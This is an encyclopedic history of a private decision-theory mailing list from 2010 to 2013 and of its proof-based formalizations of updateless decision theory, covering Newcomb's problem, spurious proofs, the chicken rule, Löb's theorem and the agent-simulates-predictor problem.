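# The decision-theory-workshop mailing list and proof-based updateless decision theory, 2010 to 2013

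## The mailing list and the problem it worked on

Decision-theory-workshop was a private mailing list on Google Groups. From 2010 at the latest, a handful of programmers and independent researchers used it to study how a computer program should choose when other programs can predict or copy it. They started from updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal that Wei Dai, an independent researcher, had published in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Wei Dai had described in words how an agent should choose, and the people on the list wanted to turn this into code, or at least a definition exact enough to prove theorems about. They worked mainly with an agent that searches for formal proofs of what follows from each of its possible actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute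 until 2013, later made the work part of its own research.

### The task

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted as cousin_it, gave the shortest statement of the task in an email to the list, which he expanded for LessWrong as *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). A program, world(), takes no input and returns a number, the utility. It calls a second program, agent(), which returns an action coded as a whole number. Both programs are deterministic, and agent() can read the source code of both. The task is to write agent() so that world() returns as high a value as possible, for a variety of worlds that the programmer has not seen.

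The difficulty is that nothing in this set-up is uncertain. Since agent() is a fixed piece of code, it can return only one value, so world() has only one value too. Asking what world() would return if agent() returned something else is a bit like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Textbook decision theory starts from a table of options and outcomes, but here the program has to build the table itself, and every row except one describes something logically impossible.

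The standard test case was Newcomb's Problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. A player faces a box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. Action 1 is to take only the opaque box; action 2 is to take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw action 1, and left the box empty if it foresaw action 2. The case for taking both is that the contents are already fixed, and two boxes always hold $1,000 more than one. The case for taking one is that people who do so leave with a million. As a program, the problem looks roughly like this:

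```
def world():
    foreseen = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if foreseen == 1 else 0
    taken = agent()
    return opaque if taken == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

An extra call to agent() represents the predictor. Both calls return the same value, so world() returns $1,000,000 if that value is 1 and $1,000 if it is 2. No possible value of agent() yields the $1,001,000 that tempts people to take both boxes.

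Anyone can solve this particular world by replacing each call to agent() with a constant, running the program once per constant and keeping the best. A commenter asked Slepnev what his more elaborate agent added, and he conceded that for such worlds it was "not much". It does help when the predictor contains a differently written program, agent2(), that provably returns the same value, because replacing only the visible calls would miss half of the agent's influence. Nesov, another list member, added in the same discussion that world() need not contain the agent's own code, as long as the agent can prove that some part of world() computes the same thing as itself. The agent would then have to discover what it controls by reasoning about code.

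The other test case was the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gets a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way each get 1 when they could have had 2. If both run the same program, they make the same choice. This rules out the mixed outcomes, just as the $1,001,000 outcome was ruled out in Newcomb's problem, and cooperation wins by 2 to 1. Players with different programs are much harder to treat. Slepnev warned that his method explained only what an agent "could" do itself, and that an agent that used it to reason about what another agent could do would "fail miserably".

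### Updateless decision theory and its missing part

Wei Dai's post appeared on 13 August 2009, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. In UDT, the agent starts with a set of possible world programs, each with a fixed weight. When it receives an observation, it considers each output it might give in response, works out what would logically follow in every world, and picks the output with the highest weighted sum of utilities. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent uses the observation only to identify which input it is responding to, and doesn't rule out any worlds.

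Counterfactual mugging, a problem Nesov posed in March 2009, shows the appeal of not updating. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails has no reason to pay. A UDT agent still gives the heads world half the weight, so paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing.

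In February 2010 Wei Dai revised the theory into UDT1.1, in which the agent picks a whole policy, a table from observations to actions, instead of one action at a time. He restated the motivating case in a list message that he later made public in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each chooses A or B, and each gets $10 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. If copy 1 considers only what to do on seeing "1", it has no reason to prefer either letter, and copy 2 is in the same position. If the agent instead picks the policy "A on 1, B on 2", the choices differ and each copy gets $10.

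Both versions relied on a component that Wei Dai called the "mathematical intuition module" and left unspecified. It was meant to assign probabilities to logical statements such as "if agent() returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000". Slepnev wrote that Wei Dai had explained the idea to him, and that he had come to think it could not work, at least not provably, without assuming too much about how well the module behaves.

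A commenter on Slepnev's post had found a problem case. Let world() return 1000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the module assigns 99% to "agent()==1 implies world()==1" and 99% to "agent()==2 implies world()==5". Acting on these probabilities, the agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the second because the agent did return 2 and get 5, and the first because an implication with a false premise is true in logic. Scoring the module by how often it is right would therefore never expose the fault. Slepnev responded that the distinction between truth and provability seemed to be the heart of decision theory, and the list's programs accordingly relied on proofs.

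### Formal proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a proof in it is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check such a proof. Members of the mailing list usually chose Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. Programs and their runs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can also express claims about what programs output. If a program halts, PA can always prove what it returns, because a proof can follow the run step by step.

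A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. If PA proved that an agent will not return 1, and the agent then returned 1, PA would be unsound. If the agent is an ordinary program, PA would also be inconsistent, because it could prove the actual output by tracing the run. If the agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program stops, PA may be unable to trace the run, so it could be unsound without being inconsistent. Slepnev wrote "inconsistent" about such a case in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) and changed it to "unsound" when a reader objected.

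One theorem about PA runs through nearly everything the list produced. PA can express the claim "S has a proof in PA", which logicians abbreviate as □S. Löb's theorem states:

If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

One example is a program that searches all PA proofs in order and stops if it finds a proof that the program itself stops. It is not obvious whether the program ever stops. But PA can prove that if such a proof exists, the search will reach it and the program will stop. This is the theorem's premise, with "the program stops" as S. So PA proves that the program stops, and since PA is sound, it does.

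The theorem also limits what PA can prove about itself. When S is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agents that list members designed ran into this limit, and some of them made use of the theorem.

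### Who took part

The archive is private, so outsiders can know of it only from messages that members reposted and from LessWrong threads in which members referred to the list. No founding date is public, but the list was running by April 2010. The older of the two list messages in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* is dated 12 April 2010 and answers one that Nesov had sent the day before.

Four people appear repeatedly: Wei Dai, Nesov, Slepnev and Gary Drescher, who had published *Good and Real*, a book on physics, choice and ethics, in 2006. Slepnev claimed priority only for his particular formalization. He wrote that it built on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", in which an agent controls a fixed mathematical fact by being part of what determines it. He traced Nesov's idea to Wei Dai's UDT, and UDT to timeless decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute,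 had proposed in that theory that an agent choose as if it were settling the output of the abstract computation it carries out.

Drescher's best-known contribution was "agent simulates predictor", a problem in which extra computing power hurts the agent. He sent it to the list in April 2010. Like Slepnev, he was careful to give credit, and said he had distilled the problem from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

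The message of 12 April gives some idea of how the members argued. Nesov wanted to treat the environment as a function of the agent's strategy (its table of inputs and outputs) and ignore how the agent computes it. Wei Dai answered that this was impossible in general. Suppose a predictor shows the agent a million boxes and has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to choose. The predictor had 10^100 steps of computation, plus any shortcuts it could find. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps and cannot see the predictor's code. The outcome depends on whether the predictor could anticipate the computation that led to the agent's choice, and hardly at all on which box the agent picks. Two agents with identical strategies may differ in how predictable their computations are. The example seems decisive against Nesov's requirement as he had put it, but it leaves open what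 should replace it.

Wei Dai sent his own attempt at a replacement to the list on 25 January 2011. In this "UDT2", the agent chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. He called it the most promising approach he had to some of UDT's problems and asked whether anyone had other ideas. When he reposted the message years later, he was no longer very happy with it.

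In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), listed five open questions, including Drescher's problem. The last was the general case of agents who know each other's source code and play a game with unequal payoffs. Nesov and Drescher joined the discussion in the comments, and Slepnev warned other readers that the exchange relied on "a whole lot of previous discussion" on the mailing list.

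### A small clique, and whether to publish

Slepnev was uneasy about the list being private. When he published Drescher's problem on LessWrong in May 2011, he asked whether the site could produce the insights such problems needed, "or should we keep working as a small clique?" One reader replied that the clique was barely active and could go weeks or a month without an email. The same reader thought an open forum would lower the average standard of discussion but still yield more good contributions, and granted that a venue not run by the Singularity Institute had some advantage. Elsewhere, a LessWrong user complained that the list had drawn attention away from decision theory on the site.

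There is decent evidence that keeping the list private wasted effort. Under Slepnev's halting-oracle post of December 2011, a reader suggested two ways to tell meaningful statements about untaken actions from meaningless ones. Slepnev replied that the list had already discussed both, and congratulated the reader on finding them so quickly. Another reader proposed giving agents a small chance of acting at random, which the list had also discussed. Slepnev, who had just become a research associate of the Singularity Institute, ended the post by saying he was "still a fan of working in the open".

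Commenters on that post also discussed a joint paper. Nesov had suggested in an email of 4 January that they could now write the material up, and Slepnev thought Wei Dai and Drescher should be co-authors. The reply was that the group should first work out games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which an attempt on the list had failed to do. Identical programs with identical payoffs were easy. Different programs were harder because the known solutions favored one outcome in advance, and for unequal payoffs the group had "no foothold at all". Slepnev was ready to publish before all of this was solved. The paper seems never to have appeared. *Timeline of decision theory*, which runs to 2018, does not list one, but this is weak evidence because it also omits most of Slepnev's posts.

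Some members also hesitated because they doubted whether they should be doing the research at all. In LessWrong discussions around early 2012, Wei Dai wrote that he had "mostly stopped" working on decision theory because it seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI. The members had discussed whether to publish papers on UDT, and he now wondered why no one had raised the danger then. He thought that results would attract new researchers, who would drift from the harmless problems to the dangerous ones, and that secrecy would not hold. The right decision theory and a few other key pieces might be enough to build a general AI. Using invented numbers, he argued that research that made safe AI ten times as likely and unsafe AI only 1.1 times as likely could still do net harm if the chance of safe AI was small enough to begin with. For instance, if the chances started at 0.5% for safe AI and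 60% for unsafe AI, the first would rise by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 6. Wei Dai preferred to leave the problem until people could run emulations of human brains on computers or had raised human intelligence in some other way.

Nesov thought that waiting meant losing. He saw decision theory as inseparable from the theory of safe AI because it clarified what preferences and decisions are. He believed that a few people falling silent would hardly slow anyone else down, and that the chance of ever succeeding mattered more than the risk in any given decade. He put the chance of never solving the problem at about 95% if people worked on it before brain emulation arrived, and 97% if they did not. He thought the group's current ideas were too weak to be dangerous and that the time for secrecy would come later.

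Wei Dai and Nesov both considered success without brain emulation very unlikely, but they disagreed about whether emulation would improve the odds much. Wei Dai thought it would make the race fairer, while Nesov expected unsafe projects to benefit just as much. Both estimates were guesses based only on judgment, so the difference of two percentage points between them means little.

In practice the work stayed public, and Wei Dai stayed involved. MIRI (2013) listed him, Drescher and Slepnev among the confirmed participants of a decision theory workshop that September, and a LessWrong user asked him whether he was worried about throwing fuel on the fire. In May 2014, when someone announced a new Google group for technical research on safe AI, a commenter, evidently Nesov, pointed out that the decision theory mailing list covered similar ground but was dormant, and wondered whether to revive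 it. The new group's founder had never heard of the list.

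## Choosing an action by searching for proofs

The agent that Slepnev published in August 2010 finds out what its actions lead to by proving it. The programmer sets a maximum proof length, and the agent then does two things:

1. It goes through every formal proof up to that length and notes each one that ends in a statement of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", for any action A and any utility U.
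2. It picks the statement with the largest U and returns the A that belongs to it.

In Newcomb's Problem, the search finds proofs of "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000". Both proofs are short because the statements follow from the code of world(), regardless of how agent() is implemented. The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

### Why the agent does not mislead itself

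Since the agent returns 1, any implication that starts with "agent()==2" has a false premise and is therefore true. "agent()==2 implies world()==5000000" is just as true as the sensible version. Why does the agent never find a proof of it and take both boxes to get five million?

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* explains that when the agent acts on a statement, it makes that statement's premise true. If it found a proof of the five-million statement, it would return 2, making the premise true, but world() would return only 1000. The formal system would then have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. The agent therefore always gets the payoff given in the statement it acts on. Once it has found the proof of a million for action 1, it cannot end up with less, and only action 1 yields that much.

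A commenter extended the argument to show that the agent will not find any second utility for action 2, even a low one. If it had also proved "agent()==2 implies world()==0", then this and the proof of 1000 would show that agent()==2 leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the five million. The proof of that would be only a little longer than the other two combined, so if it fit within the limit, the agent would find it and return 2, which is the case already ruled out.

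Another reader asked why the agent could not follow the same reasoning. It would conclude that it was going to return 1, infer that agent()==2 was false, and could then prove anything about action 2. But the reasoning assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. A proof that traces the agent's run would also establish what it returns, but the run includes the entire search, so the proof is too long for the search to find.

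Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, concluded that a decision problem should not specify what the agent controls. Suppose the programmer writes Newcomb's Problem as world3(action), where the agent's choice is an input and a separate program, agent2(), makes the prediction. This form suggests that the agent controls only the input, and an agent that assumes this will take both boxes. Nesov recommended substituting the agent's output for the input, so that the program has no inputs and the agent has to find by proof every way the result depends on its choice. The result is already fixed, but the agent cannot yet prove what it is. By acting, the agent settles statements like "agent()==1" and whatever follows from them. *Ambient decision theory*, a reference entry, describes the approach as UDT with first-order logic in place of the mathematical intuition module.

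Nobody could run such a search on a realistic problem, and Slepnev called the approach "completely impractical". He thought an agent that accepts proofs from elsewhere, for instance by reading books on game theory, might be closer to reality. A year and a half later, he showed that accepting proofs from elsewhere could go very badly.

### Spurious proofs

The 2010 agent is safe because it compares everything up to the limit and takes the highest promise. An agent that acts on the first proofs it comes across has no such protection. Let U() return 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it takes action 2, and suppose the search happens to produce these two theorems first:

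```
A()==1 implies U()==5
A()==2 implies U()==0
```

The agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 1. This makes "A()==2" false, so the second line is true. PA can even prove it, since a proof can trace the agent's run to the end and show that the agent did not return 2. Both lines are theorems, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. A proof like that of the second line is called spurious because its validity depends on the agent not taking the action.

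Benja Fallenstein was the first on record to see that spurious proofs threatened UDT. Others wondered whether an opponent could exploit them by planting misleading material in its own source code for the agent's proof search to find. Nesov doubted this at first, reasoning that a proof about what the agent does on reading that same proof would have to contain itself, and so be longer than itself. But he suspected that a self-referential trick might get around this, and he conceded the point when Slepnev sent one to the mailing list.

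Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, published it that March. The agent A receives a proof as its input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works on the problem by its own means. To avoid the trouble with length, a short program Q() generates the proof, so that the proof can refer to Q() instead of quoting itself. The world is the same as before:

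```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Let X be the claim that action 1 gives exactly 5 and no other action gives more. X has two halves: if A(Q()) is 1, then U() is 5; and if A(Q()) is anything else, then U() is at most 5. Q() goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. Suppose X has a proof. Then Q() finds it and passes it to the agent, which checks it and returns 1. U() then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Q() therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes 5 instead of 10.

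None of these steps contains an error, and the agent checked its proof correctly. I think the example refutes the idea that an agent can safely trust any source of valid mathematics, but it relies on a program built to deceive.

Slepnev also described how the same thing could happen by accident. If U() has to run a long computation just before it returns 10, the genuine proof that action 2 is best must follow that computation and becomes much longer, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore it and stays about as short. An agent that saves time by starting with the actions likely to have short proofs, which seems harmless, may then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same agent might choose the right action because of a spurious proof.

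### Why the length limit was unsatisfactory

The 2010 agent avoids these problems if its limit is high enough to include the genuine proofs. The required limit depends on the world program, which the programmer has not seen. Slepnev complained in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the limit was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program alone.

Simply removing the limit is unsafe. There are infinitely many proofs, so the agent could never compare them all and would need a rule for when to stop. If it stops once it has one proof for each action, it again relies on whichever proofs it finds first.

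By then the list had considered two tests for separating spurious statements from serious ones. The first was to call "P implies Q" spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The second was to accept statements that are provable without looking at the agent's code. But the agent does not receive the world program already divided into itself and everything else, so it would first have to find all the copies of itself.

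Later work also counts against judging counterfactuals by proof length. In the argument examined in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one step infers from the agent's action that its proof search must have succeeded. The inference is valid, but it goes from effect to cause. When people imagine acting differently, they normally hold fixed what led up to the action and change only what follows from it.

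### The chicken rule and the halting oracle

Nesov had found the main ingredient of a repair by April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." In December Slepnev sent the list a thought experiment with a halting oracle, and Nesov pointed out that his rule gave a much cleaner result there. Slepnev wrote up the combination. The agent A uses the oracle to ask whether statements have proofs of any length in a formal system S, such as PA, and follows three steps:

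1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

For Newcomb's Problem, two lemmas show that the agent takes only the opaque box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000". Both follow from the code of U(), as they did for the 2010 agent.

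**Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". With Lemma 1, this would prove A()≠1, since U() cannot return both numbers. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so S would have proved something false. If S proved that the agent takes neither action, the agent would return whichever it checked first, and S would again have proved something false. Neither can happen if S is sound.

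Step 1 therefore never applies, step 2 finds exactly the two intended utilities, and step 3 returns 1. The proof also works for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. S cannot prove Lemma 2, because the proof assumes that S is sound. Slepnev thought that a stronger system, such as standard set theory, could probably prove it.

The agent is optimal in the limited but exact sense that it takes an action if S proves that action is best. This works in a deterministic world because S cannot trace the agent's computation through its oracle calls, and so cannot prove which action the agent will take. One reader objected that a halting oracle cannot answer questions about programs that themselves call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent uses the oracle only to check whether an ordinary proof search, which does not call the oracle, would halt. The statements that the search tries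 to prove do mention the oracle, but S needs few assumptions about it beyond that it gives the same answer to the same question.

Nobody can build a halting oracle, so this is more a definition of a good choice than a design for a program. The agent also gives up if even one action lacks a provable utility, however good the others are. A reader suggested assigning such an action a utility of 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call the result optimal, since worlds containing such actions often come from games between unequal players, for which he had no good solution.

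There is a good argument that agents of this kind need the chicken rule, though it looks arbitrary. Suppose an agent follows only steps 2 and 3, and its search looks at low utilities first. If S proved A()≠a, it would also prove that a leads to every utility. The agent would find a low one first, prefer another action and not take a. If the search order is simple enough, S can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if A()≠a is provable, then A()≠a". By Löb's theorem, S then proves A()≠a, and the agent passes over a even if a is the best action available. Benson-Tilsen concluded in *UDT with Known Search Order* that, for simple agents that know their own search order, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behavior.

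### Doing without the oracle

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, from January 2012, went back to a time limit. It argued that step 3 can fail when utilities are real numbers, because even a halting oracle can't always tell whether two real numbers are equal. The proposed agent instead looks for proofs of "A()=a implies U()≥u", where u is a fraction, and takes the action with the highest u when time runs out. It needs no chicken rule, for the same reason as the 2010 agent. Slepnev thought this looked mostly right, but the oracle had been meant to remove the arbitrary limit.

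A commenter proposed that the agent keep an upper and a lower bound for each action and act as soon as the ranges no longer overlapped. This makes the agent vulnerable to spurious proofs again. If the system quickly proves A()≠1 in Newcomb's Problem, it can set the value of action 1 at exactly 0 and the value of action 2 at exactly 1000. These ranges do not overlap, so the agent takes both boxes.

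Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, adapted the chicken rule to agents that could actually run. He compared it with the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. That proof works because a program that can run its would-be predictor can always do the opposite of what was predicted. An ordinary agent can do this to its own proof system, but only for a limited time. Nesov argued that this is enough, because the agent only has to be unpredictable until it has decided.

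Suppose the honest proofs for Newcomb's Problem have length at most L, and that the agent goes through proofs in order of length. If it found a spurious proof no longer than L, it could combine it with the honest proof for the same action to prove that it would not take that action. The combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2L. The agent therefore first checks all proofs up to that length, and if one of them rules out an action, it takes that action. A sound system cannot prove that the agent won't take an action it then takes, so there is no spurious proof of length L or less.

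The programmer still has to know L. A commenter pointed out that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so extending the check might lengthen the proofs about the agent and therefore increase L. Nesov agreed that this was possible, though it does not happen in Newcomb's Problem, where the honest proofs do not use the details of the agent's code.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* followed eleven days later and described an agent that works out the proof length itself. The agent searches until it has a proof for every action and notes the length of the longest. It then applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to a far greater length. If the rule does not apply, it takes the best action it found. This removes the fixed constant, but the agent is safe only if the genuine proofs are not vastly longer than the spurious ones.

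### What the agent imagines when it imagines acting differently

In March 2013 a LessWrong post raised a subtler objection to the chicken rule in the version with an oracle. The objection used models, which in logic are structures in which all the axioms of a system are true. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of PA, but other models also contain infinitely large "numbers". PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model of PA. So when the agent proves "A()=a implies U()=u", it has shown that U() returns u in every model in which it takes action a.

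In the ordinary numbers, the agent takes only one action, so everything it concludes about the others must come from the strange models. The chicken rule guarantees that the agent takes each action in some of these models. In them, it can take the action because one of the extra "numbers" counts as a proof that it will not. The discussion of the December 2011 post had already produced a lemma about the action a that the agent checks first. If PA proves A()≠a, the agent returns a, and PA can verify that it does, so PA proves both A()≠a and A()=a and is inconsistent. To consider what would happen if it took one of the other actions, the agent may therefore have to consider a world in which arithmetic is inconsistent and it acts only to contradict a proof.

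The order in which agents check their actions can matter when there are two agents. Suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are identical except that one checks "cooperate" first and the other checks "defect" first. In a model of PA where every statement has a "proof", each player takes the action it checks first, so one cooperates and the other defects. PA cannot prove anything that is false in one of its models, so the player that checks "cooperate" first cannot prove that if it cooperates, the other will too, even though the difference between them seems irrelevant.

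One reply proposed dropping the chicken rule and using a stronger oracle to survey every theorem of the form "A()=a implies U()≥u". The agent would take the action with the highest u, or report an error if there was no highest. Löb's theorem defeats this proposal too. If PA proved that the agent reports an error, it would also prove that each action leads to arbitrarily high utility, so there would be no highest u and the agent would report an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent reports an error, and the agent does report one.

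The next suggestion was to go through the theorems of PA in order and take the first action that any of them rules out. With two players, this works only if PA can prove that the orders they use lead to the same action. The critic replied that rearranging the rule would not help in general, because PA has a model in which everything is provable, and what the agent can prove about its choices always depends on what happens in that model.

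## When more computing power or missing proofs lead to bad choices

The agents described so far choose badly when they find a misleading proof first. In April 2010 Drescher sent the list a problem in which the agent finds no misleading proofs and still does badly. The problem, "Agent simulates predictor" (ASP), is Newcomb's Problem with a predictor too weak to simulate the agent. The predictor relies instead on a general understanding of how the agent reasons, while the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full.

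### Agent simulates predictor

Slepnev turned the problem into programs in the spring of 2011. The agent searches all proofs up to length M, and the predictor all proofs up to a much smaller length N. To make up for its short search, the predictor has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's formal system is consistent. In outline:

```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
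    return opaque if agent() == 1 else opaque + 1000

def predictor():
    # search all proofs up to length N
    # if one shows what agent() returns, return that
    # otherwise return 2

def agent():
    # search all proofs up to length M
    # return the action with the highest proved utility
```

Since M is so large, one of the agent's proofs traces the predictor's entire search and ends with the result. The agent therefore knows the exact amount, X, in the opaque box. From this it proves that action 1 leads to X and action 2 to X + 1000, so it takes both boxes. It would take only the opaque box if it also proved that action 1 leads to more than X + 1000, which it could do only if its formal system were inconsistent.

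The predictor can follow this argument without knowing X, because it knows that the agent will find some value for X and its extra axiom excludes the inconsistent case. It therefore has a short proof that agent() returns 2, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent made a correct deduction about the box, but would have done better with a decision procedure that takes one box and is simple enough for the predictor to see that it does.

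More computing power harms the agent here because it lets the agent trace the predictor's run before deciding, and the agent then treats the prediction as settled. In the ordinary version, the agent cannot do this, so it has to reason about how the prediction depends on its own choice.

A later model by Slepnev gives one side more computing power and the other stronger axioms. In the first case, the predictor searches PA without limit, while the agent has a limited search in standard set theory, which proves that PA is sound. The agent can then prove that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, and therefore that the box will be full if and only if it takes one box. It takes one box and gets the million. In the second case, the two sides swap systems and search limits. The agent can again trace the predictor's search, and again gets $1,000. One reader thought that taking both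 boxes might be right in the second case, since the agent does not know that the predictor's system is consistent, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that one box leads to $0 and never proves that it leads to $1,000,000.

Wei Dai later traced ASP to a bargaining game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human reasons that the agent will foresee their number and choose the best response to it, so the human writes 9 and the agent writes 1.

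### Whether the problem is fair

Several LessWrong readers thought the problem was flawed. One argued that it assumes the predictor both does and does not predict correctly. The predictor is in fact correct, since it expects the agent to take both boxes and the agent does. Another reader said the problem was ill-posed because a world should depend only on the agent's strategy, a requirement Wei Dai had already disputed on the list.

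A better objection is that the formal version depends on an asymmetry that Drescher's description does not mention. The predictor has an extra axiom stating that the agent's system is consistent, and without it the predictor could not prove what the agent will do. The agent cannot have a matching axiom about the predictor's system, because each system could then prove its own consistency, which would make both inconsistent.

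Slepnev's first version also left open what the predictor does if it finds no proof. He suggested that it leave the opaque box empty, as in the outline above. Someone proposed a predictor that looks only for a proof of one-boxing and fills the box if it finds one. This does not help, because the agent can still trace the search and treat its result as fixed.

One reader asked whether the agent could prove that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. It could, but the agents of the time had no way to act on that conclusion. Finding the long proof does no harm if the agent then ignores it, and Slepnev said he would like a decision theory that ignored such proofs automatically.

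The argument resumed in January 2019 in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong discussion. The poster pointed out that no decision theory can do well on every problem, because some are blatantly unfair, such as one that punishes everyone except agents who choose alphabetically. Newcomb's Problem is different because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. In ASP, the complexity of the agent's reasoning also matters, so perhaps nobody should expect a decision theory to handle it. The poster answered the complaint that better prediction ought not to hurt an agent by saying that this is "just life" among other agents.

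Wei Dai replied that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP does this for bargaining. He also saw no reason to think ASP was impossible to solve. If one theory did well on problems like ASP and another did well on the rest, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faced and then use the matching theory. But the weak predictor must be able to foresee the result of that extra step too, which makes this argument less decisive.

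Another commenter imagined a long series of ASP problems in which later players can simulate all the earlier rounds. A predictor that learns from experience would come to expect whatever the agent regularly does, regardless of the agent's source code. The series therefore seems fair, although in a single round the predictor has nothing to learn from.

### Wei Dai's related cases

Wei Dai described a version of this problem before Drescher did, and later called it "unintentional simulation". Two UDT agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent A must decide within 10^100 steps of computation, and agent B within 3^^^3. In this notation, 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. While B works out what follows from cooperating and from defecting, it is likely to find a proof that traces A's entire computation. A's choice then looks fixed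 to B, so B defects. If A can foresee this, it has no reason to cooperate either.

A long enough proof search by B turns up a simulation of A as one of its proofs, even though B does not set out to simulate A. An agent therefore cannot avoid the problem by deciding not to simulate the other.

Wei Dai used Drescher's trick of turning a game into a Newcomb problem to construct two more cases in a message of 12 April 2010, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In one, the predictor simulates the agent exactly for 10^100 ticks and predicts one-boxing only if the simulated agent chooses one box within that time. The real agent has 10^200 ticks. If it takes more than 10^100 ticks to choose, the simulation runs out of time and the opaque box is empty.

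In the other case, which has a million boxes, the agent does better if it is hard to predict, so its additional 10^50 ticks may help. Wei Dai noticed that UDT seemed to compute for too long in both his first case and ASP, but he was not sure the two failures had the same cause.

### Choosing a program and a time to stop

Wei Dai designed UDT2 to handle all of these cases. The original UDT picks an output and UDT1.1 picks a policy, while UDT2 picks a program to become and when to become it. The choice therefore includes how long to think, and the agent can commit itself before it learns too much.

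For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Wei Dai had in mind a program he called K, which simulates the original agents A and B and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within a certain time. If A becomes K, B may still prove that this happens, but the proof no longer gives B a reason to defect, because B can easily work out that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. B's best choice is therefore to become K, and then both cooperate.

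Wei Dai sketched how an agent might make such choices. The mathematical intuition module runs continuously, and the agent interrupts it at intervals to ask what would follow if it became a given program now. One option is to let the module run for another period and ask again. The agent switches to the program with the highest expected utility.

UDT2 could also handle the problem in which two copies each get $10 only if they choose different letters. If the module treats the copies' decisions as correlated, each copy would become the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". UDT1.1 gets this result because its designer built in the instruction to ignore the input until the end. Wei Dai thought that UDT2 also solved ASP and his two Newcomb variants, but left out the details "unless someone asks".

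Wei Dai never made the proposal precise. It depends on the intuition module, the part of UDT that nobody knew how to build, to judge the consequences of becoming each program. The Prisoner's Dilemma solution also needs both agents to choose the same K, with the same time limit, although many similar programs would work as well. Wei Dai said only that it "seems plausible" that A would choose K. In 2019 he still thought that UDT2 did better than UDT1.1 on ASP, but found it less elegant than he had hoped.

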